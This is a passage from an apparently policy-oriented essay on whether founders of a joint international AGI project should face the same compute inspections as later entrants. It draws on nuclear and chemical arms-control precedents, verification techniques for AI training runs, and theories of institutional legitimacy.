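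Hibbs expects that inspecting the weapon states more today would somewhat reduce the sense of unfairness but would not win over the states that withhold support from other non-proliferation measures, because most non-nuclear states care more about disarmament.

### Why India stayed out and Brazil refused the next step

India objected to a treaty that divided states into two classes, but it refused to join mainly because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, with China on one border and Pakistan on another. No inspection offer could address that reason. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In terms of the earlier condition for joining, India valued staying out too much for better treatment inside the treaty to change its decision.

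One state's refusal could also keep others out. The National Security Archive recounts that Pakistan would not join without India, and that Argentina and Chile would not sign without Brazil. Winning over an important state may therefore bring in its neighbours too.

India later obtained terms similar to those of the weapon states. Under an agreement in force since May 2009, it decides which of its facilities are civilian and opens those to the IAEA, while keeping its weapons programme. In return, other countries lifted most of their restrictions on nuclear trade with it, more than three decades after its first test. Hiroshima Prefecture lists 16 Indian facilities under safeguards, more than in all five weapon states together. A strong state considering a joint AGI project could conclude that it would get better terms by holding out, provided it is able to wait.

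Brazil originally saw the NPT as an affront to its sovereignty and an obstacle to "peaceful nuclear explosive devices", which some governments then hoped to use for large construction works. By the time Brazil joined in 1998, it and Argentina were already inspecting each other, but it has never accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2025 it told other NPT members that the protocol was voluntary and pointed to a text they had all adopted in 2010, under which comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally once nuclear weapons have been completely eliminated. Brazil can therefore answer a request for deeper inspection by asking when the five recognized nuclear-weapon states intend to disarm.

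Brazil objects to unequal treatment, but it also wants to protect the design of its enrichment centrifuges, and it is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Some other countries without the Additional Protocol probably have reasons unrelated to inequality. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 47 states with safeguards agreements but no protocol, and many of them have almost nothing to inspect.

Even so, Brazil's case shows a problem with unequal terms that can't be seen in treaty membership figures. Partial reciprocity may have been enough for the inspection rules of 1968, but when the IAEA needed stronger ones, reluctant states could cite the old inequality as a respectable reason to refuse. A joint AGI project would face this problem sooner, because its checks would have to change as chips and training methods changed. New members that had put up with one-sided terms at the start could resist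 every later improvement to the checks.

### How far the analogy holds

The NPT let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to all other members. The United States had never promised to stop making weapons, so inspectors at American reactors could not have caught it breaching the treaty by making them. A joint AGI project may instead forbid all its members, including founders, to do large training runs outside the project. Forethought's draft does this, except for runs the project approves. A founder could then cheat in the same way as an entrant, and entrants would need evidence about founders for the same reason that Egypt wanted evidence about Israel. The case for checking founders is therefore much stronger than the case for checking the United States was in 1968.

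The precedent would fit better if the founders claimed a similar privilege, such as a treaty clause allowing only them to train above the limit on their own account. Entrants would then know that the founders were exempt. They could object to the rule, but there would be no promise by the founders to verify. Founders who cite the NPT to defend one-sided inspections should be willing to ask openly for the exemption that went with them. If they would rather say that the ban binds everyone, the NPT does not support inspecting only the entrants.

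Civilian facilities also matter more in AI. The United States made the material for its bombs mainly in a separate military complex, so opening its power stations to inspectors would have revealed almost nothing about its arsenal. AI chips aren't separated in this way. A commercial data centre that serves customers could also be used for a forbidden training run, and companies own most of America's AI chips. An AI version of Johnson's offer could therefore give entrants much better evidence than the original did, if inspectors made full use of it.

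Taking it up as sparingly as the IAEA has would waste that advantage. Suppose a founder listed 17 data centres, the number of eligible nuclear facilities in France, and hid a run in one of them. Inspectors who chose three at random would have an 18% chance of visiting the right one. They would have no chance if the run was in a data centre the founder had excluded on national security grounds. The earlier arithmetic implies that about 79,000 H100s could finish a run at Forethought's limit in a year, so an exclusion that is nearly harmless in the nuclear case could hide a complete violation here.

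Delay could also matter more to an entrant in an AGI project. Thirteen years passed between Johnson's speech and the agreement that put his offer into effect. West Germany could tolerate the delay because it had American protection and lost little by waiting. An entrant that stopped its own training in return for a promise of future inspections might not learn that the promise was empty until a founder had built AGI. It would have good reason to want a binding agreement, with inspectors already at work, before it gave anything up.

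Finally, American allies welcomed the offers most warmly. Forethought's plan would make Germany, Japan and Canada founders, so the states that the nuclear bargain won over would be setting the terms for new members. The most important new members would probably be China, which was exempt under the NPT, and India, which refused to join it.

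## Founders' security concerns

If China joined a joint AGI project with reciprocal checks, it would have a say in who inspects American data centres and would see some of the results. Many officials in Washington would probably reject reciprocal checks for that reason alone. The security case against these checks has four premises: founders hold the most valuable secrets, inspections would expose those secrets, some entrants are rivals or have poor security, and nobody can undo the loss.

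The premise about valuable secrets fits some founders much better than others. American companies have most of the leading models, and Dutch and South Korean companies make machines and memory chips that few others can match. New Zealand has far less to protect. Some entrants have valuable secrets too, and American intelligence agencies would like to see inside China's chip factories. The value of these secrets is a good reason to protect them in every state, but it doesn't justify exempting a state because it joined early.

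Poor security is a wider problem than rivalry, because secrets can also be stolen from a friendly government. Suppose 20 members receive the full inspection reports, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing them to a hostile intelligence service. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one member loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only the technical secretariat keeps the full reports, and it is as secure as a single member, the chance is 5%. The secretariat would be a more tempting target, however, so its risk might be higher. Founders can therefore reasonably object to giving every member the full reports, but they could limit who reads them and still accept inspections.

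Some losses are more permanent than others. A thief who copies a model's weights can keep using them, and the owner can't take them back. Training methods lose value as the field advances, so a founder could reduce the damage by releasing its records late. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer long delays for this reason and inspecting states to prefer short ones. With a year's delay, a founder might finish a prohibited model before inspectors saw its records.

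### What each kind of access could reveal

The premise that inspections expose secrets needs the most unpacking, because different checks expose very different things.

| Access | What it could reveal besides compliance |
|---|---|
| Lists of chips and their locations | How much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis, and which buildings to attack |
| Repeated visits to count chips | How often chips fail, and how the operator connects and cools them |
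| Records of power, network traffic and chip use | When a company runs its experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work |
| Rerunning declared training | Code, data and other training methods, and possibly the weights |
| Tests of a finished model | Its abilities and weaknesses |
| Interviews with staff | Whatever the staff know, including training methods |

Inspectors can count chips and measure power use without access to a model's weights. A dishonest inspector might plant a device that helps someone steal the weights later, but guards can search visitors and watch them. A founder that rejects every inspection to protect its weights therefore also rejects checks that pose little risk to them.

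Military work is harder to protect. If inspectors may visit every cluster except one, they can infer something about the one they may not visit. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might seal and monitor chips inside movable containers, then take the containers to undisclosed locations. Inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were, so inspections would not reveal where to aim a missile. So far this is only a direction for research.

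### How much access an agreement needs

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, developed a model of this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. One state in the model could arm, and another could monitor it. Without an agreement, the first state tries to arm in secret. The second either puts up with this or responds at great cost, for example by building more weapons of its own or attacking. An agreement can save both states these costs, but the first will comply only if

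δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period. S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the first state could receive for complying. G is how much better off that state would be if it armed successfully than if it were punished. k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is how much states value the next period relative to this one. The left side is the expected loss when cheating is discovered, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

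For example, let δ = 0.99, S = 20, G = 50 and k = 2. If an attempt to cheat has a 20% chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring needs about a 25% chance of detecting it. For a state that can cheat faster, with a 30% chance of success in each period, the required chance of detection doubles to about 50%.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, because inspectors who see more learn more about the inspected state's weaknesses. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to be that open. If the minimum chance of detection is 70% and the most the inspected state can safely allow is 50%, no inspection plan can satisfy both states.

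If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum to the inspection it could safely accept. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always reach an agreement, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, and that monitoring would never need to be perfect. The founders' security problem therefore comes from the other information inspectors learn.

The model assumes that everyone finds out immediately when a state succeeds in arming, because the state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. This may not hold for AI, since a founder that secretly built AGI might prefer to hide it and extend its lead. If so, the founder would risk less by cheating, and entrants would need better monitoring than the formula suggests.

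### Two inspection disputes

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

In Iraq, thorough inspections had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes, which also protected him from assassination. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had weapons. A founder that turned inspectors away only to protect its security could face the same suspicion.

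In the early 1980s, during negotiations over the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators eventually agreed on a narrower plan. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there.

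Soviet leaders came to believe that their military objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Founders' governments should be similarly sceptical when their own agencies and companies say that no inspector can safely enter a building, because a company might be hiding a security lapse or a disappointing model.

The historical evidence for the model is suggestive but hard to separate from politics. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the conflict was mostly from what officials believed, and officials who opposed an agreement had reason to exaggerate the risk of espionage. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make adversaries willing to sign agreements, including ones with intensive verification.

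### Applying the model to founders and entrants

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states could arm. A joint AGI project would therefore need a workable range for each state that promises to limit its training. The invented percentages below show how the ranges could differ.

| Inspected state | Minimum chance of detection | Maximum safe chance | Workable range? |
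|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant with few chips | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| China | 50% | 40% | No |
| Leading founder, ordinary inspections | 70% | 50% | No |
| Leading founder, better protection for secrets | 70% | 80% | Yes |

The leading founder could finish a large training run much sooner than a small entrant, so it needs closer inspection. But its secrets are also worth more to a rival, so it can safely accept less inspection. China has a similar problem, although it has fewer chips than the leader, so a large run would take longer and inspectors would have more time to detect it.

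The third row shows only that ordinary inspections can't verify the leading founder's promise. Founders could use it to argue that they should inspect entrants and remain exempt themselves, but if the leading founder made the promise and let nobody check it, entrants would have to stop their own large runs relying only on its word.

Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and inspections to be less dangerous where civilian companies own the relevant sites. Both points favour the United States. But Harack and colleagues conclude that outside monitoring alone cannot reliably show whether a state follows rules about AI training.

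### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks technological progress could make agreement harder, even if it lets inspectors learn more from less access. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the same analysis that detects a prohibited training run can also find secrets in apparently harmless data. For example, a series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, the reports might also reveal when the company's next model is due.

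The inspected state also has to worry that a rival could keep today's records and study them with better tools in five years. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better tools raise the chance of detection from a given amount of access, but they also raise the value of what leaks. Whether agreement becomes easier depends on which effect is larger. Daley's article gives good reason to test for leakage, but he measures neither effect and so doesn't show that better tools will do more harm than good.

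He describes how the problem could get worse over time. A state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves other states less sure that it is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand closer inspections. The demand increases the first state's fear of spying.

Daley illustrates the politics of verification with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Founders and new members could similarly agree about what a sensor can detect and still disagree about whether that is enough.

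Daley's main requirement is "filterability". Evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else an inspection might reveal, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not meet this standard. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring of frontier computing can meet it against a hostile government.

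His argument also depends on both sides wanting some restraint. He has in mind an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about large training runs. If a lead in AI could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, he writes, the leader would have no incentive to take part. Better filters would remove a founder's honest objection to inspection, but they wouldn't persuade a founder that wanted to win alone to accept it.

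### Ways to protect secrets during inspections

Managed access has the longest record. Chemical inspectors have used it for decades, but it has no comparable record in AI data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random, or restrict sample analysis to checking for relevant chemicals. In a data centre, guards could cover screens and lead inspectors straight to the racks they had chosen. This would hide code and most business information, but inspectors would still learn the building's size, its cooling system and, over several visits, how often chips needed replacing.

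A technical secretariat could keep the raw findings from member governments and tell them only whether a state had complied. Each side would have to trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows that this arrangement can fail even when inspectors formally work for an international organisation. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) finds that international bodies carry out a disproportionate share of inspections between adversaries, and suggests that institutional credibility matters. The study came out of a short research sprint and can't show that using an international body made those inspections succeed.

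Monitoring devices could replace some of the people. Harack and colleagues favour devices that do one narrow job and sit outside the AI chips, for example in network equipment. Rival states would struggle to check a cutting-edge chip for hidden functions, but they could build a simpler device together using older manufacturing methods. The device might record a cryptographic commitment, a short string that can later be used to check whether a file has changed without revealing the file. A founder could then keep its training records secret until the agreed time for checking them, but could not swap them for false ones undetected.

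Such a device would hide the content of the traffic, but its records could still show when a cluster was busy. Harack and colleagues think some devices outside the chips could be ready after several months of focused work, though they leave open the time and cost of recording traffic commitments across whole data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that states could quickly add to existing data centres. The document is a working paper intended partly to find where specialists disagree, so governments should not treat the system as a tested design.

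### A data centre that both sides can trust

The most ambitious protection in the Oxford report is a neutral data centre that both sides build, guard and monitor. The inspected state would bring in its training records, and the inspecting state would bring in its tests. The computers would check the records against the earlier commitments, run the tests and release only the result, so neither state would see the other's data. Both states would have to approve anything that entered or left, and each might keep the right to erase or destroy the computers if it suspected an attack.

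The leading founder could use such a facility to show that a declared run had stayed within the rules without giving its code to a rival. The facility could not detect runs missing from the founder's records, so the project would still need to look for hidden chips. The facility would also hold some of the world's most valuable secrets in one building. Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start immediately, but they acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Harack (2026) later suggested in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets, but for this facility that is only a hope until its security problems are solved.

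If an automatic test gives an unclear answer, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors inside the facility examine selected records and send out a single yes or no. The assessors' memories can't be erased like a computer's, so they might have to accept limits on their later work or, in extreme cases, live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most situations.

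An AI auditor might be easier to contain than a human one. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an auditor that runs inside secure hardware, studies the confidential material and answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It also writes a detailed explanation that only the inspected party can decrypt. That party could show the explanation to a court if someone later disputed the verdict.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when inspectors ask many questions. Suppose a founder's largest training run could be any of 1,024 sizes. An inspector could find the exact size in ten questions by asking each time whether it was above the middle of the remaining range. The project should therefore fix most of the questions in advance. If the rule is a limit of 10^27 FLOP, new members need to know whether a run exceeded it, but not how far below it the run was.

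Zero-knowledge proofs would solve part of this problem by proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at the necessary scale. Some faster methods give up part of the secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that checks whether a particular model produced an answer but reveals information about the model. Baker and colleagues note that several earlier methods also fail to hide a model's architecture. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reports that earlier research found limits on short proofs for some kinds of computation, even when privacy isn't required.

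According to Daley, recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. That is useful evidence that engineers can test for leakage, but it doesn't show that a whole inspection system would protect secrets from a government with spies, satellites and years of stored data.

The inspected state could also review every message that leaves the system. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), which concerns commercial AI services, argues that users should be able to inspect each disclosure, because even tightly controlled outputs may reveal more than intended. A founder could have the same right, as long as it could not secretly block an unfavourable verdict. One way to prevent this would be to tell every member whenever the founder objected to a message.

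### Exemptions under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Founders might find it simpler to accept equal inspections and keep a right to refuse the dangerous ones. The United States did something like this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons and gives all members the same inspection duties. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. The suspected state may use managed access to protect its secrets, but it may not turn the inspectors away. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority.

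The law that the US Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The law also forbids sending inspection samples to laboratories abroad, a condition the Senate had set when it approved ratification. The convention contains neither exemption. The national security exclusion in America's nuclear protocol is at least part of its agreement with the IAEA, whereas Congress added these limits on chemical inspections on its own.

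If other members copied the American law, the United States would lose as well. Russia or China could refuse a challenge inspection on the same grounds and quote the American wording. The ban on exporting samples could do similar damage. When inspectors can't settle a question on site, the convention has at least two approved laboratories analyse the sample, so that members don't have to rely on one government's scientists. If every state kept its samples at home, other members would have to trust a laboratory in the country under suspicion.

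The harm done by the exemptions is hard to judge because no member had ever carried out a challenge inspection when Baker and colleagues reviewed the record in 2025. The exemptions probably aren't the only reason for the lack of inspections. A government that makes an accusation may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, risk retaliation and face embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

The convention handles secrets better by requiring a state that gives inspectors less than full access to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. Under a similar rule, a founder that refused to open a hall used for military work might let inspectors measure the hall's power supply to show that it could run only 2,000 chips. Entrants would then know that the hall would need decades to complete a run at Forethought's limit, and the inspectors would learn little about the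 work. Entrants would have no such assurance if a president could simply refuse.

### The other founders' security

Eight of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal would have good security reasons to want checks on the ninth, the United States. If the United States secretly trained AGI outside the project, Japan and Canada could lose their influence over the technology as completely as any new member could. Their kill switches would not stop that training run, and their intelligence agencies could easily miss it.

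The founders' premise about permanent losses also applies to a secret AGI project. If one succeeded, the United States' partners couldn't reverse it, just as the United States couldn't take back stolen weights.

The difficulty is that the costs and benefits of inspection fall on different states. In the earlier illustration, a breach cost an entrant 20, and reliable checks cut the chance of a breach from 0.3 to 0.1. If the same numbers apply to the eight other founders, the checks are worth 4 to each of them and 32 altogether. Suppose the inspections also create a 20% chance of a leak that would cost the United States 50, for an expected cost of 10. The group gains much more than the United States loses, but an American government that considers only its own secrets would refuse. (A leak to a rival could hurt the partners too, which would make the checks less attractive.)

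The United States might still have selfish reasons to accept these checks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the country could convince adversaries that its powerful AI systems would not threaten their existence. Harack and colleagues warn that a state fearing a major shift in power may start a war to prevent it. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, evidence to the contrary could make Americans safer, even if collecting it exposed some secrets. But such evidence would be hard to produce because researchers have not solved several technical problems in verifying claims about AI systems.

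American AI companies have recently become more willing to let outsiders in. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The two pledges weaken the claim that no outsider can safely work near a frontier model. They are much weaker evidence that a foreign inspector could, since a company can choose evaluators it trusts.

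The reported pledges do not give foreign governments access to the companies, a role in choosing the evaluators or a right to read their findings. Even the evaluators' access may be contentious. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) describes AI companies as reluctant to let auditors examine their models closely, for fear of losing trade secrets and private data. How much authority auditors should have is still unsettled. An embedded evaluator with enough access might notice a secret training run at Anthropic or OpenAI, but would not see one at another company or in a government data centre. Japan and Canada might not hear about either run unless the American government agreed to share the findings.

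## Whether unequal checks undermine the coalition's legitimacy

A founder can have sound security reasons for keeping inspectors out, but it would still be asking other states to obey a rule that it cannot show it follows itself. Critics would probably call such a project illegitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines an institution as legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Ruling means making rules and penalizing noncompliance or rewarding compliance, as a joint AGI project would do if it cut off trade with states that broke its training limit.

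A project can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. If its leading founder cheated without getting caught, the project might be widely trusted without deserving it. False rumours could also lead people to stop supporting a well-run project. Surveys can show whether people think a project has the right to rule, but deciding whether they are correct takes moral argument.

Perceived legitimacy also depends on whose views count. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, traces standards of legitimacy partly to the communities that must accept an institution's authority. For a joint AGI project, these would include entrants' governments, the companies that own the chips and, in democracies, the voters. People in Washington might find one-sided checks reasonable while people in Delhi find them outrageous.

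### Three tests for a global institution

Buchanan and Keohane require less of a legitimate institution than of a just one, because people disagree about what justice requires and progress towards it depends on having institutions that work. Unequal treatment of entrants therefore doesn't by itself prove that a project is illegitimate. The project would have to do badly on one or more of three tests.

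The first is minimal moral acceptability, which means the institution doesn't persist in serious injustices, especially violations of basic human rights. A one-sided project would probably pass, since extra inspections of Indian data centres don't violate anyone's human rights.

The next test is comparative benefit, which is whether the institution provides something valuable that states could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do much better and the transition would not be too burdensome. One alternative here is the same project with checks on its founders. That may not be feasible if the United States would leave rather than accept the checks, but then the United States could create the obstacle and use it as an excuse for refusing checks. Buchanan and Keohane's partial answer is that when the people in charge of an institution could make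 it much more effective and persistently fail to, this suggests that they are incompetent or not serious about its purpose.

A project with one-sided checks would have most trouble with the test of integrity, which compares an institution's conduct with the procedures and goals it proclaims. One of Buchanan and Keohane's examples is the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. They presume an institution illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine the goals it uses to justify itself. A project that forbade all large outside training runs but checked only entrants would leave at least three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity unchecked, on the figures given earlier. Founders could avoid this inconsistency by admitting that the checks existed only to restrain latecomers, but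 latecomers would then have less reason to support the project.

An institution that fails one test may still be legitimate. In Buchanan and Keohane's account, its claim to legitimacy gets stronger as it meets more of the three tests and meets them more fully.

Outsiders also need enough information to apply the tests. Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and the ability to penalize it if it doesn't. Under Forethought's voting rules and one-sided checks, entrants would have the limit of 10^27 FLOP as a standard for judging the United States. But they would have no information from inspections, and the United States could block any penalty.

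Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The buyer can reasonably assume the worst. A founder has better reasons for secrecy than a car seller, though, and Buchanan and Keohane accept that good reasons can sometimes outweigh the presumption in favour of transparency. The founder could also let the technical secretariat carry out an inspection and report only whether it had found a violation. That would establish whether the founder was complying, but Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to know enough to challenge the standard. For example, a report that said only "compliant" wouldn't help an entrant that might want to argue that 10^27 FLOP had become far too high a limit.

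### The argument from a common danger

A more direct objection to one-sided checks starts from the reason for having a training limit at all:

1. If a common danger justifies a rule, the rule should bind everyone who poses the danger.
2. The founders hold most of the world's AI computing power, so they pose at least as much of the danger as entrants do.
3. Exempting the founders therefore contradicts the reason for the rule.

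The first step is most convincing if the danger does not depend on who is training the model. Forethought's draft treaty defines "safe" AGI partly by the risk of losing control of it, and developers could lose control of a model in Texas as easily as in Guangdong. One of Forethought's main aims is also to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, and it proposes kill switches specifically to guard against the United States. This implies that the leading founder is one of the dangers, so founders who accept Forethought's reasoning could not exempt themselves by arguing that the main danger is deliberate misuse by hostile governments.

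A rule can bind the founders without anyone inspecting them, so the argument also depends on the claim that members can't rely on the rule without evidence that others are following it. That claim is very plausible for large training runs, which a state could conduct in secret and which might give it a lasting advantage. But it supports equal assurance, which doesn't require identical inspections.

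The second step is true of the United States but much less so of the founders as a group. New Zealand has few chips, so exempting it would hardly matter. Computing power also measures what a state could do and is weak evidence of what it intends. The United States has about 75% of world capacity and China about 15%. If the danger from cheating were proportional to capacity, the United States would have to be five times less likely to cheat than China for the two to pose the same danger.

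The danger a member poses isn't quite proportional to the number of chips it has, because about 79,000 H100s can complete a training run at Forethought's limit in a year. More chips make such a run quicker and easier to hide, but they aren't needed to make it possible. China and the United States could both do it, and most other entrants could not. A founder might add that its laboratories are more careful than others, so the same run would be safer there. That may be true, but entrants would need to see something of those laboratories to know.

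Whether founders contradict themselves by refusing the checks they demand of new members depends on the reason they give. If they say that large unsupervised runs are dangerous wherever they happen, they can't consistently exempt themselves. They could consistently say that they trust only themselves, but new members are unlikely to share that view.

An exemption could also weaken entrants' belief that AI is dangerous, which makes them willing to host inspectors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that states accepted costly and intrusive nuclear inspections because they were strongly convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If the country that knows most about AI refuses the same precautions, others may conclude that it doesn't believe in the danger. More worryingly, they could conclude that it does believe in the danger and wants to be the only one with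 the technology.

### How founders could defend the difference

Founders could defend unequal checks by pointing out that they invested first, when the project might still fail. Under Forethought's proposal, they would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would pay 52% of the total. But this already buys it 52% of the profits and a majority of the votes, and a large investment is no evidence that the investor has no second project.

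Founders would not necessarily contribute more than entrants, either. The eight other founders would hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average. An entrant that bought 5% would pay more than twice as much as the average founder in that group, yet only the entrant would have to host inspectors. The founders' early risk is real, but it shrinks as the project proves viable and new members buy in. At most, that risk justifies a temporary difference in checks, and a larger share of the profits would be a more fitting reward.

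The defence from domestic oversight is better because it concerns evidence. American journalists, courts and congressional committees already watch the government and the AI companies. Buchanan and Keohane put a lot of weight on such outsiders. Officials know that many independent groups hold bits of information about them, and they can't predict when someone will combine those bits, so they have a reason to behave. If this works well in the United States, entrants might need fewer inspections there to be equally confident.

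However, domestic oversight has serious limits as a substitute for inspection. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic governments, which answer to their own citizens, tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. A congressional committee that learned of a secret AGI programme might keep quiet because it decided the programme was excellent for Americans. Congress might also never find out. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew what it was for.

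This defence also applies to any state with a free press and strong courts, so it can't justify a privilege for having joined first. It can justify lighter checks on both Canada and Brazil, for as long as each country stays that open.

Founders could also say that entrants agreed to the terms. Buchanan and Keohane think the continuing consent of democratic states matters a great deal but isn't enough for legitimacy. They doubt that a weak democracy's participation in the WTO is voluntary when staying out would hurt it so much, and entrants with little bargaining power would be in much the same position. They also think that a government that violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on by signing. On this view, India's signature would count for more than China's, although China would have been freer to refuse.

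Consent given once can also lose its force over time. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an institution. Forethought's interim terms could last until five years after AGI, when the founders might need nothing from anyone and a refusal to renew would have little effect. Consent can justify unequal checks for a limited period, provided that entrants can reconsider while they can still withhold something the founders need.

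The best defence of unequal checks is that an unequal joint project may be better than none. Lefkowitz (2016) allows in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are undemocratic and did not come from a free and fair agreement. Buchanan and Keohane add that powerful states are generally less of a threat to weak states when they dominate an institution than when they act outside one. Kenya may well be safer with an American AGI project that has eight partners and some kill switches than with one that has neither.

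This is a good reason for Kenya to support the project, or at least not to obstruct it, but a poor reason for the founders to leave the inequality alone. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might be legitimate despite failing one or two tests if there is no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if the institution has the resources and political will to correct the fault. Founders who mean to stay exempt for good don't meet the last condition. Those who intend to accept checks later might, but only if they do so before AGI is built, because a five-year exemption is permanent in practice if a founder builds AGI in the fourth year.

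### Whether legitimacy costs effectiveness

Some founders might concede all this and still prefer one-sided checks because they think a more legitimate project would be less effective. Political scientists have studied a similar trade-off in the rules for admitting new members to institutions. Many institutions require every existing member to agree, which lets weak members demand something in return for their votes. The usual explanation is that powerful states accept this rule because it makes the institution more legitimate.

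Schneider and Urpelainen (2012), in *Accession Rules for International Institutions*, also found a strategic reason for unanimity. In their formal model, an applicant facing a unanimous vote doesn't know how firmly the weaker members will hold out, so it is unsure how much it must reform to get in. If membership is valuable enough, the applicant reforms more than it otherwise would, to be safe. The powerful members then get an institution that is both more effective and more legitimate.

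An example with invented numbers shows how this could work with inspections. Suppose membership is worth 10 to an applicant. The burden of opening a few data centres is 2 and the burden of opening all of them is 4, whether or not the applicant gets in. Opening everything is sure to satisfy the existing members, so that option is worth 10 − 4 = 6. If the applicant opens only a few, there is a chance p that some member vetoes its entry, so that option is worth 10(1 − p) − 2. Opening everything is better when p is above 0.2. If membership were worth only 5, p would have to be above 0.4.

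According to Schneider and Urpelainen (2009), an earlier working paper, the predictions are consistent with how the WTO, the EU and NATO admitted new members. All three had much to offer applicants, as the model requires.

Forethought's draft would produce much less of this useful uncertainty. An applicant that is willing to invest and obey the rules is admitted unless two thirds of the votes are against it. The United States has enough votes to block that majority by itself, so an applicant with American support would not need New Zealand's vote.

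The model concerns votes on admission, so it can't show what would happen if founders accepted inspections. It does give a reason to check whether the trade-off exists before accepting it. Inspecting founders would make the project more legitimate and would also help detect cheating, since the inspections would cover most of the chips that could be used for a hidden run. A trade-off arises if inspections leak secrets, or if the United States stays out because of them.

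### What accusations of hypocrisy do to public support

A project also has to punish violations, and democratic governments find that easier with public support. An entrant accused of hiding a training run could answer that the founders don't let anyone check them for hidden runs. Answering criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct is known as "whataboutism", and Chow and Levin tested its effect on Americans in two survey experiments.

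In August and September 2021, 2,452 American adults read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a government mistreated refugees in detention centres. The offending country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random, and the United States criticised and threatened to punish it. The country then made no comment, denied wrongdoing or accused the United States of double standards. If it accused the United States, the story added that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the facts.

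| American misdeed in the accusation | Approval of US criticism | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | Down 7 points | No significant change |

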